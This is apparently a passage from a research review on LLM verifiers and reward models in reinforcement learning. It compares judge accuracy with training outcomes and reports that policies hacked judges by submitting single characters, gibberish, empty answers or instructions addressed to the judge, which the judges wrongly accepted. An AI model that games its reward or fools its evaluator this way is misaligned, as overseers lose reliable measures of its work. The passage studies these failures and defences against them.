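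Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on ten fixed inputs. They did not train a policy against it, and a policy might find other inputs that fool it. *AdvJudge-Zero*, another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, tested a similar repair by training a policy against the repaired judge. The repair consisted of searching for inputs that fooled the judge and fine-tuning it to reject them. Across ten runs with GRPO, the average number of wrongly rewarded answers fell from 655 to 42. The fine-tuning also prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge on two datasets. But a new search still found inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, and the training evidence comes from a single pairing of policy and judge.

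### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found the same failure with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the fine-tuned reasoning judge from earlier sections. Fine-tuning raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on answers that the rules rejected. Yet the policy trained on DeepScaleR began to exploit the judge after about 450 iterations by submitting a single character or a long string of gibberish.

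The verifier's written analyses show how it came to accept content-free answers. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted a single character. The verifier described this character as a set containing 0.3 and concluded that the two answers matched. In another case, the verifier only copied the gibberish answer into its analysis, then declared it equivalent to the reference.

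The same failure occurred on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged at step 400, and the policy's best average on mathematics benchmarks was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for training with rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on a test of graduate-level science questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

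The same judge before fine-tuning caused no visible hacking on DeepScaleR, although in a separate test it accepted symbols almost as often as it did after fine-tuning (23.6% against 29.5%). Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a policy from the same starting model exploited the fine-tuned version. Chance may have played a part. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, only five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed on MATH, mostly to empty outputs within about 170 steps. At that rate, a single run would fail to reveal the weakness half the time.

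### The case for answering directly

To look for weaknesses more systematically, Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds of false answer and tried each on 471 DeepScaleR problems. The false answers included symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims to be correct, and instructions addressed to the judge. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted 18.8% of them on average, up from 12.3% before fine-tuning. The most robust verifiers were the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of xVerify, which accepted 0.1% and 0.4% respectively.

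Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *RM-R1*, built these verifiers in *xVerify* to check final answers against a reference. They fine-tuned ordinary language models for one pass over 43,204 labelled examples. The answers came from many language models responding to multiple-choice, mathematics, short-answer and classification questions. GPT-4o labelled each example twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and the cases where its two labels differed. The developers also rewrote many answers in equivalent forms, with over a thousand variations of the sentence that states the result.

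The main xVerify models were about 96% accurate on benchmarks absent from their training data, around one point lower than on familiar ones. So, contrary to the claim in *RL Tango*, a verifier trained by SFT can handle unfamiliar data well, at least when it has a reference answer to compare with.

Huang and colleagues then used the 3-billion-parameter xVerify in RL on DeepScaleR, as the second stage of verification after the rules. At every reported checkpoint up to step 550, the training reward was within 0.004 of the gold reward. The gold reward came from GPT-4o, which also accepts some empty answers, so a small gap alone would not rule out hacking. But accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose to 21.7%, at least as high as with any other verifier they tried on this dataset.

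They give two explanations for why such a verifier resists hacking. First, a reasoning judge writes a passage of text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that passage, as the invented set containing 0.3 illustrates. A judge that answers directly writes no such passage. Second, training a verifier only to separate right from wrong answers encourages it to ignore style and other irrelevant features, whereas a verifier that also learns to write analyses has much more to imitate and may pick up misleading cues.

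### Does written reasoning make a judge easier to fool?

Zhao and colleagues tested something close to the first explanation. They ran four judges on the ten inputs, both with a direct verdict and with reasoning followed by a majority vote over five samples. The table shows false positive rates in percent, and the mean covers all five question sets.

| Judge | Multi-subject, direct | Multi-subject, reasoning | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning | Mean, direct | Mean, reasoning |
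|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 34.6 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 5.3 | 87.6 | 95.5 | 66.8 | 50.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0 | 30.8 | 79.1 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 41.5 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 43.4 | 83.4 | 96.7 | 80.6 | 69.4 |

Reasoning made the smaller Qwen model far easier to fool, as the first explanation predicts. It made the other three harder to fool on average, although two of them became easier to fool on GSM8K. Reasoning and voting changed together, so the table can't separate their effects, but it doesn't support a general rule that judges are safer without reasoning.

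The second explanation has better support. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on verdicts cut its rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The model answered directly both before and after, so the improvement came from the training and perhaps partly from the change of prompt. Nobody has used the same answers to train the same model to reason before giving a verdict, so a reasoning judge might have gained just as much.

Some of Huang and colleagues' results also don't fit their general finding. Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model both reason before giving a verdict, yet they accepted only 1.2% and 1.8% of the false answers on average. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the math version of the first model, accepted 12.0%. Both Qwen models reason, so something else must explain the tenfold difference between them.

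### One judge, two very different results

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the empty answers that Zhao and colleagues tested, but 1.2% of the false answers that Huang and colleagues tested. Part of the difference comes from the inputs, because Huang and colleagues did not test the opening lines of solutions. But the gap is just as wide for symbols, which both studies tested. The model accepted Zhao and colleagues' four wordless inputs 78% of the time on average on MATH problems, and Huang and colleagues' symbols 0.4% of the time on DeepScaleR.

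Zhao and colleagues' prompt includes the question, presents the response as a "solution process" and demands a one-word verdict. Huang and colleagues' prompt for untrained judges omits the question and presents the response as an "extracted answer" to compare with the reference. An empty response may look more like an unfinished solution under the first prompt and more like a mismatch under the second. Both prompts tell the judge to reject bad input, described as unclear or incomplete in one and as nonsensical in the other, so that instruction probably isn't what separates them.

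Whether the prompt includes the question seems to matter most. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their prompt and changed nothing else, the 78% fell to 3%. When they kept the question and added reasoning and voting, the 78% rose to 84%. Most of the disagreement between the studies can therefore be explained without the output format.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge that sees the question may accept a content-free answer because it solves the question itself, finds that its solution agrees with the reference, and outputs YES without properly checking the response. They occasionally observed Claude 4 doing this. This would also explain why, in their tests, Qwen judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters were easier to fool than those with 7 and 14 billion. Huang and colleagues, however, found the 72-billion-parameter model the most robust of the family.

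The evidence for it is only partial. Removing the question cut the rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics but warn against doing so elsewhere, because a judge often needs it to decide whether two open-ended answers agree. Leaving it out has a drawback even in mathematics, since the question may be the only sign that 45° and $\pi/4$ are the same answer.

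### How far the advice holds

The table lists the training runs relevant to the advice to prefer verifiers that answer directly, including the run with *Cooper*'s frozen classifier. The acceptance rates come from the two sets of fixed inputs and are comparable only within a study.

| Verifier | Output | How it learned to verify | False answers accepted | Result in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, Zhao and colleagues | verdict | no special training | 66.8% | collapse |
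| *Cooper*, frozen | number | supervised classification | not tested | collapse around step 120 |
| xVerify, 3B | verdict | SFT on labels | 0.4% | no hacking in 550 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reasoning, verdict | no special training | 12.3% | no visible hacking |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | reasoning, verdict | SFT on its own correct judgments | 18.8% | hacking on three datasets |
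| General-Verifier | reasoning, verdict | fine-tuning of an unspecified kind | 7.7% | no visible hacking on three datasets |

Policies exploited two of the three verifiers that write no reasoning and one of the three that do. The cases are too few, and their conditions too different, to show that either format is safer. General-Verifier does not fit the advice well, because it writes reasoning and accepts quite a few false answers in tests, but still gave better results than rules alone on all three datasets.

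xVerify and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B differ in much more than format, so the contrast between them may have other causes. The latter, a reasoning verifier, learned from about 20,000 of its own judgments of one strong model's answers to 1,000 mathematics problems, so it may rarely have seen a blank or garbled answer. xVerify learned from twice as many examples, with answers from many models to many kinds of question. Size is an unlikely explanation, since the smallest xVerify has a third as many parameters as the reasoning verifier and was the hardest to fool.

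None of the fine-tuned verifiers in these two studies is known to have learned to verify through RL. Huang and colleagues trained theirs by rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT. They sampled eight judgments per answer from the model, discarded duplicates and those that disagreed with GPT-4o, and trained the model to reproduce the rest. Multi-sub RM, Master-RM and xVerify also learned from labelled examples. The results therefore suggest that writing out a judgment isn't enough to make a verifier robust, but they don't test the other half of *RL Tango*'s recommendation, that the verifier should learn through RL.

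A developer choosing a verifier learns more from its acceptance rate on content-free answers than from whether it is discriminative or generative, provided the test uses the same prompt and the same kind of questions as the training run. The test takes little work because the verifier should reject every such answer, so no labeling is needed.

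## Accurate judges as rewards in long training runs

Content-free answers test a judge for one gross weakness. To choose among judges that pass, developers usually compare their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Such accuracy is a useful but unreliable guide to how good a policy each judge will train. In one study of creative writing, the more accurate kind of judge usually trained the worse policy, although a language model measured the quality and may have been biased.

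### An experiment with short stories

Raychev and colleagues chose creative writing because no program or reference answer can determine which of two stories is better. Their data came from LitBench, which pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs to give only a verdict, and used it as the gold judge. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

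The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained an answer-only judge with SFT and a reasoning judge with GRPO. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

RL improved the reasoning judges much more than imitation did. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 60.0% before training. Imitating its own successful analyses raised this to 60.7%, and imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 64.7%. RL with GRPO raised it to 83.2%. The test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, so these results are for familiar data.

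The judges then trained policies by online DPO, picking the better of two new stories by the current policy. Each judge compared a pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other. Otherwise the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

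where $y^+$ is the story the judge preferred, $y^-$ the other one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy before training. The margin $\Delta$ measures how far training has already shifted the policy towards $y^+$. Each update increases $\Delta$ with a strength proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, so the push fades as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.02$, the standard setting here, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.12 when $\Delta$ reaches 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gets there at 20. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point.

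### The more accurate judge trains the worse policy

Every 10 steps, the researchers collected stories from the policy, and the gold judge compared them with stories from other policies and other stages of training. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

When the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at a rating of 961 from the gold judge. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 around step 320, then fell to 501 by step 460. Over those 140 steps, its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The gold judge and the training judge use separate scales, so only the directions can be compared, but if the gold judge is right, the opposite movements show reward hacking.

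A policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, which was about 60% accurate, reached 542 by step 460. Training the judge with GRPO raised its accuracy by 23 points, but the policy trained with that judge ended up slightly worse.

The next table covers all eight combinations of sizes that the researchers tested with both kinds of judge. It uses a different set of comparisons, so the ratings behind it don't match those above. The last column converts each gap into the share of comparisons the answer-only judge's policy is expected to win.

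| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at peak, with 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

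The answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight cases, and five of those leads are clearly above zero. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty in the comparisons. Each curve comes from a single training run, and another run might give a different result.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, finishing an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for the others. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, stronger policies declined sooner. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though they didn't test this.

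More training can even make the same judge less useful as a reward. The researchers saved a reasoning judge at several points during its GRPO training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Because this comparison holds the model, output form and training method fixed, it is the paper's cleanest evidence that a more accurate judge can be a worse reward.

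Accuracy still has some value. Trained judges produced higher peaks than off-the-shelf ones in both formats, and increasing the size of answer-only judges led to better policies even when the judges were already larger than the policy.

### Doubts about the gold judge

Rafailov and Lile also co-wrote *Generative Reward Models*, the 2024 paper that reported generative models' advantage on unfamiliar data, so they are unlikely to be biased against reasoning judges. They also acknowledge the new study's weaknesses.

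The study compares two generative reward models that differ in both output form and training method. It includes no scalar reward model, so it isn't evidence that discriminative models make better rewards than generative ones.

A more serious problem is that the gold judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may drift back towards the preferences of their base models on unfamiliar stories. If the gold judge and the answer-only judges drift in the same direction, some of the measured advantage is just agreement between similar models. They propose comparing the gold judge with the model it was fine-tuned from on early and late stories from the same policy, but they haven't run this test.

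They did use a different model, Qwen3-235B, to compare the best stories from each side. It favored the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the gold judge's ratings imply that this policy would win about 69% of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40. With 14-billion-parameter judges, they imply 82%, and it won 25 of 40. Both implied rates lie outside the 95% intervals for Qwen3-235B's results. Qwen3-235B's comparisons therefore show a much smaller advantage than the gold judge's ratings do, and perhaps none with the smaller judges. Qwen3-235B is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so its results can't settle which of the two is closer to human taste.

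The gold judge does not penalize some flaws that readers would object to. In the setting with two 4-billion-parameter models, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The judge is given only two stories for one prompt, so it cannot detect an opening that is repeated across prompts.

The runs may also have been too short to show how answer-only judges fail. In the four highest-rated answer-only runs, the policy's rating peaked between steps 420 and 460, at or near the last recorded step. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122. Those policies seem to have been limited by changing too little during training, so the test provides little evidence about what happens after the gold rating starts to fall.

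### Good at ranking, poor at scoring

GRPO needs a score for each answer, whereas online DPO needs only a preference between two, and this creates an additional problem for generative judges. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3 preferences. The judge also learned from the annotators' written explanations. It ranked pairs of answers much better than the scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of this advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for RL.

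The usual way to get a numerical reward from such a judge is to have it compare each sampled answer with a reference answer and use the probability of the verdict token. But the judge writes an analysis first, and this usually settles the verdict, so the reward is close to binary. In a related judge that graded single answers, 42% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9.

Suppose the judge prefers four of eight sampled answers to the reference, each time with near certainty. GRPO then gives those four an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1, even if one of the four is excellent and the other three are barely better than the reference. Any ranking the judge could give within each half is lost.

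RRC gets the reward from rankings instead. In one version, the judge compares all eight answers with each other, and each answer's reward is its number of wins. If the verdicts are consistent, the wins run from 7 down to 0, and the advantages from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps. Verdicts sometimes form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the method can also look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. In the other version, the judge compares each sampled answer with a fixed set of *anchors*, which are answers a reference policy wrote beforehand, and the reward is the number of anchors the answer beats.

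The results below are for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a Llama policy of the same size that reasons before answering. AlpacaEval2 and WildBench test open-ended chat, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
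| Judge, verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Judge, wins against other samples | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| The same, majority of 8 votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

The judge beats the scalar model only on AlpacaEval2 when probabilities are the rewards, and its lead of 2.6 points could be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 805 prompts. With rankings, it wins on every benchmark, and by about 8 points on WildBench even without voting. The extra computation that rankings need doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Using 3-billion-parameter reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method about as many judgments as the ranking method, and it reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 36.4% when the reward was based on wins against other samples.

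However, a scalar model's scores can also be converted to ranks with almost no extra computation. Wang and colleagues don't report a control that does this. Their results show that ranking helps a generative judge, but part of its lead over the scalar model might disappear if both used ranks.

They also claim that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another. This is doubtful when the samples are compared with each other, because eight consistently ranked answers always get the same eight rewards, whether nearly identical or very different in quality. A tiny preference for hedged answers could then have a large effect, which is the oversensitivity that reward clustering is meant to prevent. Anchors avoid some of this, because two answers that beat the same anchors get the same reward. With eight samples and eight anchors, the anchor version takes 64 comparisons per prompt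 instead of 28, although its reported training time was shorter.

This mismatch between ranking and scoring can't explain the story-writing results, because online DPO uses the judge's preferences directly. *RRC* also doesn't test for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint of each run, so the table would not show a collapse late in training.

### Which answers the errors fall on

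Scalar models also show a gap between accuracy and usefulness. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten of them from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

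where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the proxy and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised directly against the gold model. If direct optimisation gains 10 points and the proxy gains 6, the result is 0.6.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ selection and 0.61 for PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Accuracy was therefore somewhat predictive, but proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. For mathematics prompts, the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-$n$ but only 0.15 for PPO.

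If a proxy's only flaw were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would tell developers everything. With an accuracy of $a$ on random pairs, the share of any gain in proxy score that is real would be

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big),$$

with $\pi$ here the number 3.14…, so an accuracy of 80% would mean that about 65% of the gain is real. Wen and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with their results and found outliers. In some combinations the gold reward barely declined under strong optimisation, and in others with similar accuracy it fell noticeably. Accuracy alone misses which answers the errors affect.

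The most informative test pairs for PPO matched one of the best answers to a prompt with a middling one, while those for best-of-$n$ matched a middling answer with a poor one. A plausible reason is that RL moves the policy further, so most of its later answers are fairly good and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. A benchmark full of easy contrasts between good and bad answers measures an ability that soon stops mattering in RL training.

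Raychev and colleagues make a similar point about online DPO. If the judge prefers the wrong story, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, with $\Delta$ still measured towards the better story, and the gradient changes by exactly $\beta\nabla\Delta$. Because the size and direction of $\nabla\Delta$ differ from pair to pair, two judges that are wrong equally often can push the policy in very different directions. This could explain why training with the more accurate judges produced worse policies, but the data needed to check this weren't saved.

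Some errors are harmless, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers. In the simplest case, the logit of answer $y$ (the raw score that determines its probability) grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, errors on very rare answers hardly matter. Nor does it usually matter whether a bad answer gets a very low reward or only a fairly low one, as long as the reward is below average.

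A reward model can help training by scoring a mediocre answer too low. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 0.30, an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 0.01, and worthless answers otherwise. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of $0.30 \times 0.34 \approx 0.10$ and the excellent one's at only $0.01 \times 0.84 \approx 0.008$, so training first favors the mediocre answer and may continue to do so for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01. The excellent answer's logit still grows at about 0.01, but the mediocre one's now shrinks. An accuracy test would count this error against the reward model even though it helps training.

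Shang and colleagues use this analysis to weight ranking errors by their expected harm. The weighted accuracy usually predicts the final policy's quality better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

Even a scalar model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor reward if its scores barely differ. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

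$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, while reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, the gradient almost vanishes, and Razin and colleagues prove that it can't recover quickly. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

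They tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained reward models on pairs of the policy's own answers, pairs from UltraFeedback, or a mixture of the two. They also made a flattened version of the gold reward, which ranks all answers perfectly but gives them similar scores. They normalised all scores to a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
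|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. Combining variance with accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the deliberately flattened one helps make the figure for accuracy negative, so they shouldn't be taken as typical.

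These experiments used RLOO, an RL method that subtracts the average reward of the other samples but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, which would cancel the effect of shrinking all the scores by the same factor. Flat scores may therefore matter less in GRPO, at least until the differences between them are smaller than the noise. Saturated judges have a different problem, because rewards near 0 and 1 can have high variance without showing which of the winning answers is best.

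Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model can separate one policy's answers well and give nearly equal scores to all of another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy but was inaccurate, so training with it raised its own score the most but did not give the highest gold reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model works in best-of-$n$ selection, but that an important factor in RL is whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of models.

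A developer could instead test several judges in short training runs, but that favours judges with widely spread scores, which improve the policy fastest at first. In Razin and colleagues' longer runs, the gold reward of policies trained on proxy models levelled off sooner than that of policies trained directly on the gold reward, and sometimes fell. A 320-step trial would also have favoured the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The story-writing policy trained by that judge had its highest rating at step 320, far above any the off-the-shelf judge's policy reached, but it had lost the lead by step 460.
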